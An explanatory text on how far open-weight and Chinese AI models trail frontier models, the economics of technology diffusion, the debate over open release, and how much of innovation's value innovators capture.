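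The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry. In January 2026, eight agencies issued a manufacturing policy that included guidance supporting it. The government documents Reuters reviewed contain no instructions for companies to distil American models. Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

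## How long AI leads have lasted

By most measurements, the best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, were about four to ten months behind the best closed models in 2026. Developers of closed models sell access but keep the weights to themselves. The best closed models come from American companies and most of the best open ones from Chinese companies, so this gap is also a rough estimate of how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

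### Counting the months

A simple way to measure a lag is to pick a score on a test, note when a closed model first reached it and when an open-weight model first did, and count the months between the two dates. Researchers then repeat this for other scores. Here is an example with invented models:

| Score to reach | First closed model to reach it | First open-weight model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
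| 40% | A (scored 42%), January 2025 | X (scored 47%), July 2025 | 6 months |
| 50% | B (scored 58%), June 2025 | Y (scored 61%), March 2026 | 9 months |
| 60% | C (scored 71%), December 2025 | Y (scored 61%), March 2026 | 3 months |
| 70% | C (scored 71%), December 2025 | none yet | unknown |

The three finished lags average six months. But model Y ended a nine-month lag and a three-month lag on the same day, so no single figure describes how far behind it was. It was better than a closed model released nine months earlier and worse than one released three months earlier. Researchers can report both figures as a range, or draw a smooth curve through the closed models' scores and read off a date in between.

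The dates are less certain than they look. If nobody tested an important model, another one may wrongly appear to have reached a score first. Scores also vary by chance, so a model that scores 50 percent might have scored 49 if tested again. Researchers usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a score early by luck and makes the open models' lag look longer.

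Like the tile makers' finished lags, these figures cover only the past and can't show when an open model will reach 70 percent. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag both backwards and forwards in time for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 was about as good as the best American models from five months earlier. But if Chinese models kept improving at their recent rate, they would take about 11 months (plausibly 9 to 14) to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

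### What the measurements found

AI models improve so quickly that the best ones soon score close to 100 percent on a new test, which then no longer distinguishes them. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score depends on the model's capability c, the test's difficulty d, and a slope a that describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

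score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 0.1, a model 8 points more capable scores 69 percent. Epoch AI finds the capability, difficulty and slope values that best fit all its scores, so it can compare models with scores on different tests. A model needs results from at least four tests to be included in the index, according to Epoch AI.

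In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no gap. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI calculated the lag differently. For each day, it found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. This method makes the lag look shorter, because an open model can count as caught up even if its estimated score is slightly lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag rose to six months.

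The performance gap also suggests that four months is too short. The gap averaged 8 points, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured the lag in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a security flaw or working out what a program does, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

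Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on the network attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability. Open models were also about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

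A 2026 comparison of 17 tests used the threshold method from the example above. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

| What was measured | Method | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Average time to reach a statistically similar index score | October 2025 | 3 months |
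| General ability (Epoch AI) | Daily comparison with earlier leading models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public tests | Dates of reaching set scores | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests | Dates of reaching set scores | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking ability (AISI) | Release date of the closed model with the most similar results | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | Date when closed models reached the same index score | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

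### Why the answers differ

How far a model appears to trail the leaders can depend on the choice of tests. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the leaders on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, but scaling01 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Short programming problems and tasks that require a model to use software tools make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was particularly good at programming.

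Results can differ this much even within hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, but did worse than both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 was also far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

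Followers may also have more trouble with long tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, for the first 11 steps of AISI's 32-step attack, then got stuck. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI considered the long attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them.

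Open models probably do better on public tests partly because of contamination, meaning that the questions, and sometimes the answers, have ended up in their training data. Developers can also train a model on problems very similar to those in a popular test. Closed developers may do this too, but they have more customers whose everyday work can show them what to improve. If open developers depend more on tests, the gap could be even larger in ordinary work than on private tests.

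In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis gave Kimi K3 a higher combined test score than Fable 5, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. The researchers attributed this preference partly to Anthropic's better software for using the model.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, researchers often run Chinese open-weight models through an outside hosting company instead of sending the questions to the developer. If the company sets a model up incorrectly, this can lower the model's score in ways that are hard to notice. OpenAI also had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and that access may have raised the closed models' scores.

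Six or seven months is a reasonable rough estimate of the lag in 2026, since it is close to Epoch AI's stricter result and falls between the results for public and private tests.

This estimate counts from public release dates, although a developer may have been using its model for months by then. If the leader waits longer than the follower before releasing a model, the real lag is longer than it looks:

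real lag = public lag + leader's wait − follower's wait.

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, came out 15 weeks after that February date. If a leader releases its model three and a half months after building it, and a follower waits only one month, then a six-month gap between their releases means the follower is eight and a half months behind in what it can build.

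### Turnover among the leaders

The leading American companies catch up with one another much faster than open-weight developers catch up with them. GPT-4 was at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median of about seven weeks at the top.

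Companies kept the lead for longer than their individual models did, because a company's new model sometimes overtook its previous one, as OpenAI's o3-pro did with o3. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times that the lead has passed from one company to another since GPT-4.

Some of the changes may not have been real. The frontier rises by less than two points in seven weeks, and the uncertainty in a single model's score is often larger. For example, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 158, with a confidence interval of 155 to 166.

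Seven weeks is also much too short to learn a rival's new method and train a large model with it, and is closer to the time between releases. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a leading model every 51 days on average in the most recent period that Cloutier and colleagues studied, compared with every 213 days in the years before reasoning models. If two equally good companies take turns releasing models every seven weeks, each new model can take the lead even if neither learns anything from the other.

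GPT-4's long lead is better evidence of how slowly rivals caught up, because several were trying to match it throughout that year. But fewer strong developers were competing then. OpenAI's next two flagship models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also mainly attempts to make GPT-4 faster and cheaper, so the level of capability that rivals had to match hardly rose.

### The falling cost of matching an old result

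The first developer to reach a capability usually uses far more compute than those who match it later. Catch-up efficiency is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an earlier result. If one model needed 10²⁵ calculations to reach a certain score and another needed 10²⁴ a year later, the catch-up efficiency was tenfold.

Estimates range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. The lowest estimate is based on models trained between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages, such as the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's ordinary language model into R1.

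The higher estimates come from models released between 2023 and 2025 and include every stage of training. For each of 12 score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, the calculation measures how fast the compute requirement fell, based on the model that had reached that level with the least compute at each point in time. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold.

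Individual levels gave results from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so neither figure is precise. The 30,000-fold result started from xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. OpenAI's o1 had already reached a similar level and may have needed much less, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much it used. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which also used a lot of compute, the weighted average falls to 44-fold and the median stays at 16-fold. The analyst who made these calculations settled on 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure for the following year would be between twofold and 200-fold.

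The higher estimates may also include some gains that have little to do with better training. If newer models were trained more heavily for the tests, they will seem to need less compute to reach the same ability. Reasoning models also do more of their computation while answering, which doesn't count as training compute.

If F is the catch-up efficiency and a follower has 1/R of the leader's compute, the follower should be able to match the leader's result after

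12 × ln R / ln F months.

This assumes that the follower starts learning the new techniques as soon as they appear. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, R is 10:

| Catch-up efficiency per year | Time for the compute needed to halve | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

If Chinese developers really train their models with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, the lags measured in 2026 fit the higher estimates much better than the threefold estimate, which would put those developers more than two years behind.

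A high catch-up efficiency doesn't mean that the leaders can improve equally fast without more compute, because they have no stronger model to distil and may need a lot of compute to find out what works.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open-weight developers take to catch up has roughly halved with each new generation of models. They used different tests for each generation and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed one. In July 2024, Llama 3.1-405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released to developers about 17 months earlier. An updated version of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the latest generation, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, a model known for carrying out long programming tasks reliably.

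The halving of the catch-up time depends on which models are compared. The original R1 matched some of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months, but it was 12 points behind on the combined score that Cloutier and colleagues used, so they reasonably waited for the updated version. In the latest generation, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to match it. With the original R1 and GPT-5.2, the catch-up time would rise from about four months to six.

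The comparison of 17 tests found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since widened on both public and private tests. The public and private tests use separate sets of questions, so it is less likely that a few odd tests produced the result. But R1 was an unusually fast response to a new idea, so measuring from its release exaggerates how much the gap has grown.

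Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but the increase is too small to be conclusive. The later estimate is well within the earlier one's confidence interval, and Epoch AI changed its calculation between the two estimates.

By contrast, AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. Open-weight models from most of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data, also found that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between 4 and 8 months.

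Open developers certainly catch up faster than they did in 2023 and early 2024. DeepSeek-V2 came out about 14 months after GPT-4 and only just matched it. Most of the speed-up had happened by the time R1 came out. Later results conflict on whether the lag has grown or shrunk, and the differences between testing methods are larger than any trend since R1.

Predictions depend just as much on which test is used. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the recent trends on both indexes and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but would never catch up on Epoch AI's.

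By late November, Chinese developers seemed to be falling behind. Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI, Google and Meta also had better models than any Chinese company. In July, Kimi K3 had ranked third on the index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Recent changes to the index's tests contributed slightly to Chinese models' drop since then.

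Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese developers' lag behind American ones, now three to six months, could grow to about nine months. The forecast assumes that American defences against distillation will hold Chinese developers back further. Limits on renting chips may add to the delay, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed some releases because of them.

The time open-weight models take to match Mythos Preview could be a better measure of the lag. When AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability. It warned that its July results don't predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump. If one first matches Mythos Preview at the end of 2026, the lag will be almost nine months.

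## How an innovation reaches the public

Rivals can learn to make a new technology years before most people use it. In 1900, nearly 20 years after the first electric power stations opened in New York and London, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. People have adopted AI models much faster, though many still use them for only a small part of their work.

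### The S-shaped curve

The number of people using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, much like the number of firms making it. Economists often describe this curve with the logistic function,

share of users = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))),

where t is the date, K is the share of people who will eventually use the technology, m is the date when half of them do, and b is the speed of adoption.

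Suppose every builder in the country will eventually lay the tile maker's cheaper tiles, half of them do so by year 6, and b is 0.55 a year. The formula gives the share of builders using them as 10 percent in year 2, 25 percent in year 4, 75 percent in year 8 and 90 percent in year 10.

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a factor of e^b every year. As adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent, that ratio goes from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, which takes ln 81 / b years, or about 4.4/b. For the builders, b is 0.55, so the rise takes about eight years.

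In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted curves like this to American farmers' use of a new kind of seed, which breeders made by crossing different strains of corn. He tried to explain why the curves' starting dates, speeds and ceilings differed from area to area.

When farmers in an area began planting hybrid corn depended mostly on the seed companies. A hybrid that did well in Iowa might fail in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Farmers in parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn with hybrids by 1936, while farmers in parts of Alabama didn't reach that share until after 1948. Griliches (1960) points out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that it would be unfair to blame the Alabama farmers for this, since good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s. Companies had gone first to the places where they could sell the most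 seed.

### Hearing about it or gaining from it

People don't all buy a new technology as soon as they can. One explanation is that they learn about it from those who already have it. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from. It speeds up as the number of users grows, and slows again when hardly anyone is left to persuade.

Mansfield built his 1961 model on this idea. In the model, firms are more likely to adopt a technique when more of their competitors use it. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reports that among the 12 innovations he studied in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways, the time until half of the large firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

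Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) applied similar reasoning to households. In its usual form, the model assumes that people who haven't yet bought a product do so at the rate

p + qF,

where F is the share of eventual buyers who already own it. The constant p represents people who buy without copying anyone, and q represents the influence of earlier buyers. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, people buy at a rate of 3 percent a year when the product is new, and 23 percent a year once half of the eventual buyers own it. Bass tested the model on 11 products and found that it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well.

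Innovations also spread gradually because some people gain more from them than others. Suppose a tile-cutting machine saves a builder $1 per box of tiles. At a price of $10,000, it pays only for builders who will use it to lay more than 10,000 boxes. If the price falls to $5,000, it also pays for those who will lay more than 5,000. If there are a few very large builders, many medium-sized ones and a few tiny ones, a steadily falling price produces an S-shaped adoption curve, even if everybody knew about the machine from the start.

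Griliches found strong evidence that the size of the gain affected farmers' adoption of hybrid corn. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so they added more bushels on better land. A 20 percent increase would add 10 bushels an acre to a field that had produced 50, but only 4 to one that had produced 20. Farmers switched faster in areas with high yields and large cornfields. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, adoption levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent of the corn acreage, because hybrids weren't profitable on the worst land.

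Sociologists had attributed the adoption of hybrid corn to farmers' education, status and personality. Griliches thought these traits could help predict which farmers in a district would adopt it first, but they did not explain the differences between states. He also admitted that the two kinds of explanation were hard to separate, because poor farmers tended to live where corn grew poorly.

The two answers are compatible. Even in Mansfield's data, innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and more slowly when they required a large investment relative to the firm's size. A big gain is also easier to notice, so people need less persuading. Most Iowa farmers who tried hybrid seed first tested it on a small part of their land, then planted more when it did well.

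Metcalfe explains in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that researchers cannot tell from an S-shaped curve which process produced it. Suppliers may be short of capacity early on, and the technology usually improves while it spreads. Griliches was not entirely happy with a formula in which adoption depended only on time, and in an appendix to his thesis he tried an alternative based directly on profitability.

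The best way to speed up adoption depends on why it is slow. American farmers could buy tractors from 1910 but took until about 1960 to replace their horses, which long puzzled economists. Stokey describes how Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri explained the delay by adding up the full costs of tractors and horses, including the wages of the people who worked with them. Farm wages were flat until the mid-1930s and then rose sharply, which made labour-saving tractors much more attractive. An advertising campaign in 1925 would have done little to speed up adoption among farmers for whom horses were still the better choice.

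### From one country to another

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate how long after a technology's invention countries adopted it. The average lag was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

The date when a technology arrives is a poor guide to how much people later use it. Counting users also misses differences in use, because a company with one computer counts the same as a company with a computer on every desk. In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) report that when researchers measure the amount of use instead of the number of users, the logistic curve fits badly in 53 percent of the 3,921 cases where the fit could be judged. Researchers can instead measure how far a country lags by finding when the United States last had the same level of use. Spain had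 as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, so it was 13 years behind.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) distinguished late arrival from less intensive use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared each country's curve for a technology, such as telephone lines relative to national income, with a common curve. If a country's curve has the same shape but starts 20 years later, the technology arrived 20 years later. If the curve is also permanently lower, the country uses the technology less intensively.

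New technologies took an average of 42 years to reach a country. Over two centuries, this delay shrank faster for poor countries than for rich ones, so new technologies now reach poor countries relatively soon. But the gap in how much countries use them has widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western countries, which in the study include Japan.

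Income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, differences in when countries adopted technologies and how much they used them produced about three-quarters of the increase in this gap. Differences in timing mattered most in the nineteenth century, and differences in use mattered most in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri accounted for richer people's higher demand for technology, but did not try to explain why the gap in use had widened.

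*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by the World Intellectual Property Organization economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the data to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power. Average adoption delays ranged from 117 years for cotton spindles to 2 for 4G mobile networks, with 51 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. The shortest figures deserve some caution, because a country that hasn't adopted a technology yet has no delay to measure, and the 4G estimate covers only 32 countries.

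Fink and colleagues also found that poorer countries were catching up in their use of the newest technologies, and put 4G use in developing economies at 135 percent of the level in advanced ones. However, their mobile network figures include everyone who lives within reach of a signal, even people without a phone that can use it. The study is therefore better evidence that mobile networks reached poorer countries quickly than that people there use them as much as people in advanced economies do. It still found large gaps for personal computers and the internet.

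### Why factories took so long to go electric

A technology that is available and affordable may still be of little use until people reorganise their work around it. David (1990) used the electrification of American factories to argue that this was why computers had by then done little for productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned all its machines through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, manufacturers built these factories on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if workers had to carry half-finished goods back and forth as a result.

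Many factory owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been. They kept the belts, shafts and building, and gained very little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

To redesign a factory around electric motors, a manufacturer needed a new building, architects and engineers who knew how to design it, and managers who knew how to run it. An owner whose steam-powered factory still worked had good reason to wait until it wore out. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1900 and about half by around 1920. If these shares lie on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the growth rate b is about 0.15 per year, and going from 10 to 90 percent takes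 about 30 years.

Factory owners had to find these complementary inputs for themselves, even though they did not want to make motors. Other technologies need things that no single user can buy. Fink and colleagues give the example of the car, which needs roads, petrol stations and repair shops.

Firms that have adopted a technology can also take years to use it throughout their business. Metcalfe reports that in Mansfield's study of 30 American railways, more than 70 percent took over eight years to switch completely from steam to diesel engines. An adoption curve that counted railways with at least one diesel engine would have missed most of this delay.

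### Does a country gain more from inventing or from using?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that countries get ahead economically by using general-purpose technologies more widely than their rivals, whoever invented them. These technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and have uses in most industries. The usual view is that countries rise by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

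German companies took over synthetic dyes and led much of chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised manufacturing through American industry. American firms also applied basic chemical processes across many industries, although Germany had more top chemists.

Ding attributes much of the difference to skills. To spread a general technology, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to different businesses, as well as a few brilliant inventors. By this standard, he considers the United States better placed than China to benefit from AI, because computer scientists and AI specialists are likely to spread more widely through the US economy.

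Japan is Ding's main test of his theory. In the 1980s, Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and memory chips, so the usual view would predict that Japan would overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding attributes this to the faster spread of computers through the American economy. But Japan had only about half as many people, so it would have needed about twice the American income per person to become the larger economy. Its failure to overtake the United States is therefore weaker evidence for Ding's theory than it first appears.

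In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), reviewers of Ding's book generally find its history persuasive but doubt how much it helps with the future. Daniel Drezner objects that general-purpose technologies are easy to identify afterwards but hard to identify in advance. A government that prepared its schools and industries for AI might discover that green energy mattered more and needed different skills. And if the benefits take decades to arrive, few politicians will have much reason to pursue them.

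Drezner also thinks the book pays too little attention to politics, because the spread of a technology creates losers who may try to stop it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that governments sometimes deliberately block a technology, and that a country's ability to use one can depend on foreign suppliers and standards. A Chinese company, for example, may have all the engineers it needs to use AI but be unable to get enough chips.

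These objections limit Ding's theory more than they refute it. Comin and Mestieri's results, from different data, also suggest that since 1900, how much a technology is used has mattered more than when it arrived. Neither study shows that being first is worthless. A country that needs a technology for war may need it before its rivals have it, and wide civilian use 20 years later won't meet that need.

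### How quickly people have taken up AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2025, about 700 million people were using it every week, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, according to a study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that October. Both figures count accounts, so they include some people twice.

ChatGPT spread so quickly partly because people already had what they needed to use it. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection could try it for free and ask for what they wanted in ordinary language. But Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70 percent of messages sent to ChatGPT from personal accounts in mid-2025 were unrelated to work.

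Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, 3.7 percent of firms said in September 2023 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and 9.7 percent said so in early August 2025. The bureau has since widened the question to cover AI use in any part of a firm's business, so newer results aren't directly comparable.

Early adoption figures like these provide very little information about where adoption will level off. If we assume that every firm will eventually use AI, the curve through the two results has a b of about 0.54 and takes about eight years to go from 10 to 90 percent. But a curve that levels off at 50 percent passes through the same two points. By August 2027, the first curve would have reached 24 percent and the second 22 percent, a difference that a survey could easily miss.

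Counts of firms that use AI don't show how intensively they use it. A firm that occasionally asks a chatbot to write an advertisement counts as much as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. The first firm is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. To get more from AI, a firm may have to reorganise its records, decide who checks the model's work, and retrain its staff.

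Price is becoming less of an obstacle. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the lowest price for matching GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on a common knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. But these are the prices of matching an older result. Customers who always want the newest model save much less, and reasoning models produce many more tokens per answer.

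People can also run some models on their own computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Someone with such a card can use AI without an internet connection, a subscription or the developer's permission. However, Epoch AI's finding relies on test scores, and small models can do well in mathematics while lacking factual knowledge, as the smallest models distilled from R1 did.

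### Holding access back

Developers sometimes keep a model from the public because they think people would misuse it. In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, other researchers had trained and released a similar model.

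A developer that runs its model on its own servers can control who uses which capabilities. For example, it can have the public version refuse requests to break into computers and give approved security companies a version that accepts them. It can also limit the whole model to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. With these measures, the best model the public can use is less capable than the best one that exists.

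Restricting access to a model that is good at hacking gives approved companies time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. That time is limited because open-weight models were only about six or seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking in October 2026. A longer restriction will mostly keep the developer's model from people who could use a similar one.

The developer also has to decide whom to trust with the restricted model. Large software companies are easy to check, but much of the world's software depends on small teams of volunteers, who may be harder to check and less able to ask for access. If only large companies get access, attackers may turn to software that nobody has had a chance to repair.

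### The argument over open release

Open release removes this need for permission. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. A business in a country that an American developer doesn't serve can use one. Neither user has to worry that the developer will raise the price or withdraw the model. Competition from free models also gives developers of closed ones a reason to charge less.

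Outsiders can also examine an open model much more closely than a closed one. With the weights, researchers can study its internal calculations, test whether its safety training holds up, and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model. Customers who can only send prompts to a closed model have to trust much of what its developer reports, and the developer may have changed the model since their last test.

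The same freedom helps people who want to do harm. They can train an open model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and use it where the developer can't see them or ban their accounts. If the developer later discovers that the model is more dangerous than expected, it can't recall the copies.

Epoch AI demonstrated one such danger in October 2026 with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish the browser's source code, including security fixes that haven't yet reached users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to find the browser's flaws and work out how to exploit them. It produced working attacks for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

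Supporters of open release can reply that criminals also misuse closed models. If distillers could get past Anthropic's customer checks, some criminals probably can too. An open model should be judged by how much more harm people can do with it than they already could with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. In 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence of extra risk to justify restricting open-weight models, but advised the government to keep watching for it.

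The Firefox attacks are the kind of evidence the agency wanted the government to look for, but they are inconclusive. Epoch AI showed that the attacks were possible and cheap, but not that criminals had carried them out. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, and browser makers can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. But hospitals and factories often take months to install an update because they can't easily switch off the machines that need it.

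## Who gets the benefit of an innovation

Innovations have generally benefited everyone else far more than the innovators. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the value that new technology created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. The exact figure is uncertain, but studies using quite different methods also find that innovators keep less than half of the gains. In an extreme case, a hospital that runs an open-weight model pays the developer nothing, so the hospital and its patients get almost all of the benefit.

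### How Nordhaus reached 2.2 percent

Nordhaus counted only what he called Schumpeterian profits, meaning profits above the normal return on investment and risk-taking. If investors can earn 10 percent on an equally risky investment, a firm that earns 10 percent on its research makes no Schumpeterian profit.

In his model, an innovation lowers the cost of a product from C₀ to C₁, and the innovator at first charges

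P = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁),

where α is the fraction of the saving that the innovator keeps in the first year. If α were 7 percent and the cost of a box of tiles fell from $10 to $5, the price would fall to $5.35. Competitors then copy the innovation or replace it with something better, so after t years the innovator keeps only αe^(−λt) of the saving. Nordhaus set λ, the rate at which profits decay, at 20 percent a year, which fits evidence on how long owners keep renewing their patents. At that rate, the innovator's share halves about every three and a half years.

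No company's accounts show α, so he estimated it from the American economy outside farming. If innovators keep much of what they create, profit margins should be wider when productivity grows faster. With steady productivity growth of h a year, the extra margin in his model is

αh / (λ − h).

He compared margins with productivity growth in eight ways and got values of α between 5.9 and 10.4 percent. He took 7 percent as his central estimate.

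The last step is to add up all the years. Take an innovation that saves society $1 in its first year. If the saving grows with the economy at a rate g, and people discount future money at a rate r, the whole stream is worth 1/(r − g) today. The innovator's part of it is worth α/(r − g + λ). Dividing the second by the first gives the innovator's share of the total,

S = α(r − g) / (r − g + λ).

Nordhaus used 3 percent for g and 10 percent for r. He doesn't print a formula for this step, and this one gives 1.8 percent when α is 7 percent. It gives 2.2 percent when α is 8.3 percent, the average of his eight estimates. Starting from that average and changing one input at a time has these effects:

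| Change | Innovators' share of the total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| α doubles to 16.6% | 4.3% |
| λ falls from 20% to 10% | 3.4% |
| r falls from 10% to 5% | 0.8% |
| g falls from 3% to 1% | 2.6% |

Estimates of the innovator's share depend heavily on the discount rate because innovators earn most of their profits early, while the public benefits for as long as the innovation is useful. A lower discount rate gives more weight to later benefits, so it makes the innovator's share look smaller.

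The table exaggerates how much the share depends on λ, because Nordhaus's estimates of α were higher when he assumed that profits decay faster. With λ at 10 percent, his estimates of α average 3.6 percent, which gives a share of 1.5 percent. With λ at 40 percent, they average 17.4 percent, which gives a share of 2.6 percent. His own range for the share was 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

### What the figure leaves out

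The 2.2 percent covers only what innovators earn beyond their research costs and a normal return on them. The tile maker whose rivals matched it after two years kept $10 million of a $410 million saving, but had spent $8 million on research. Nordhaus would count less than $2 million of the $10 million as Schumpeterian profit, because the firm also needs a normal return on the $8 million.

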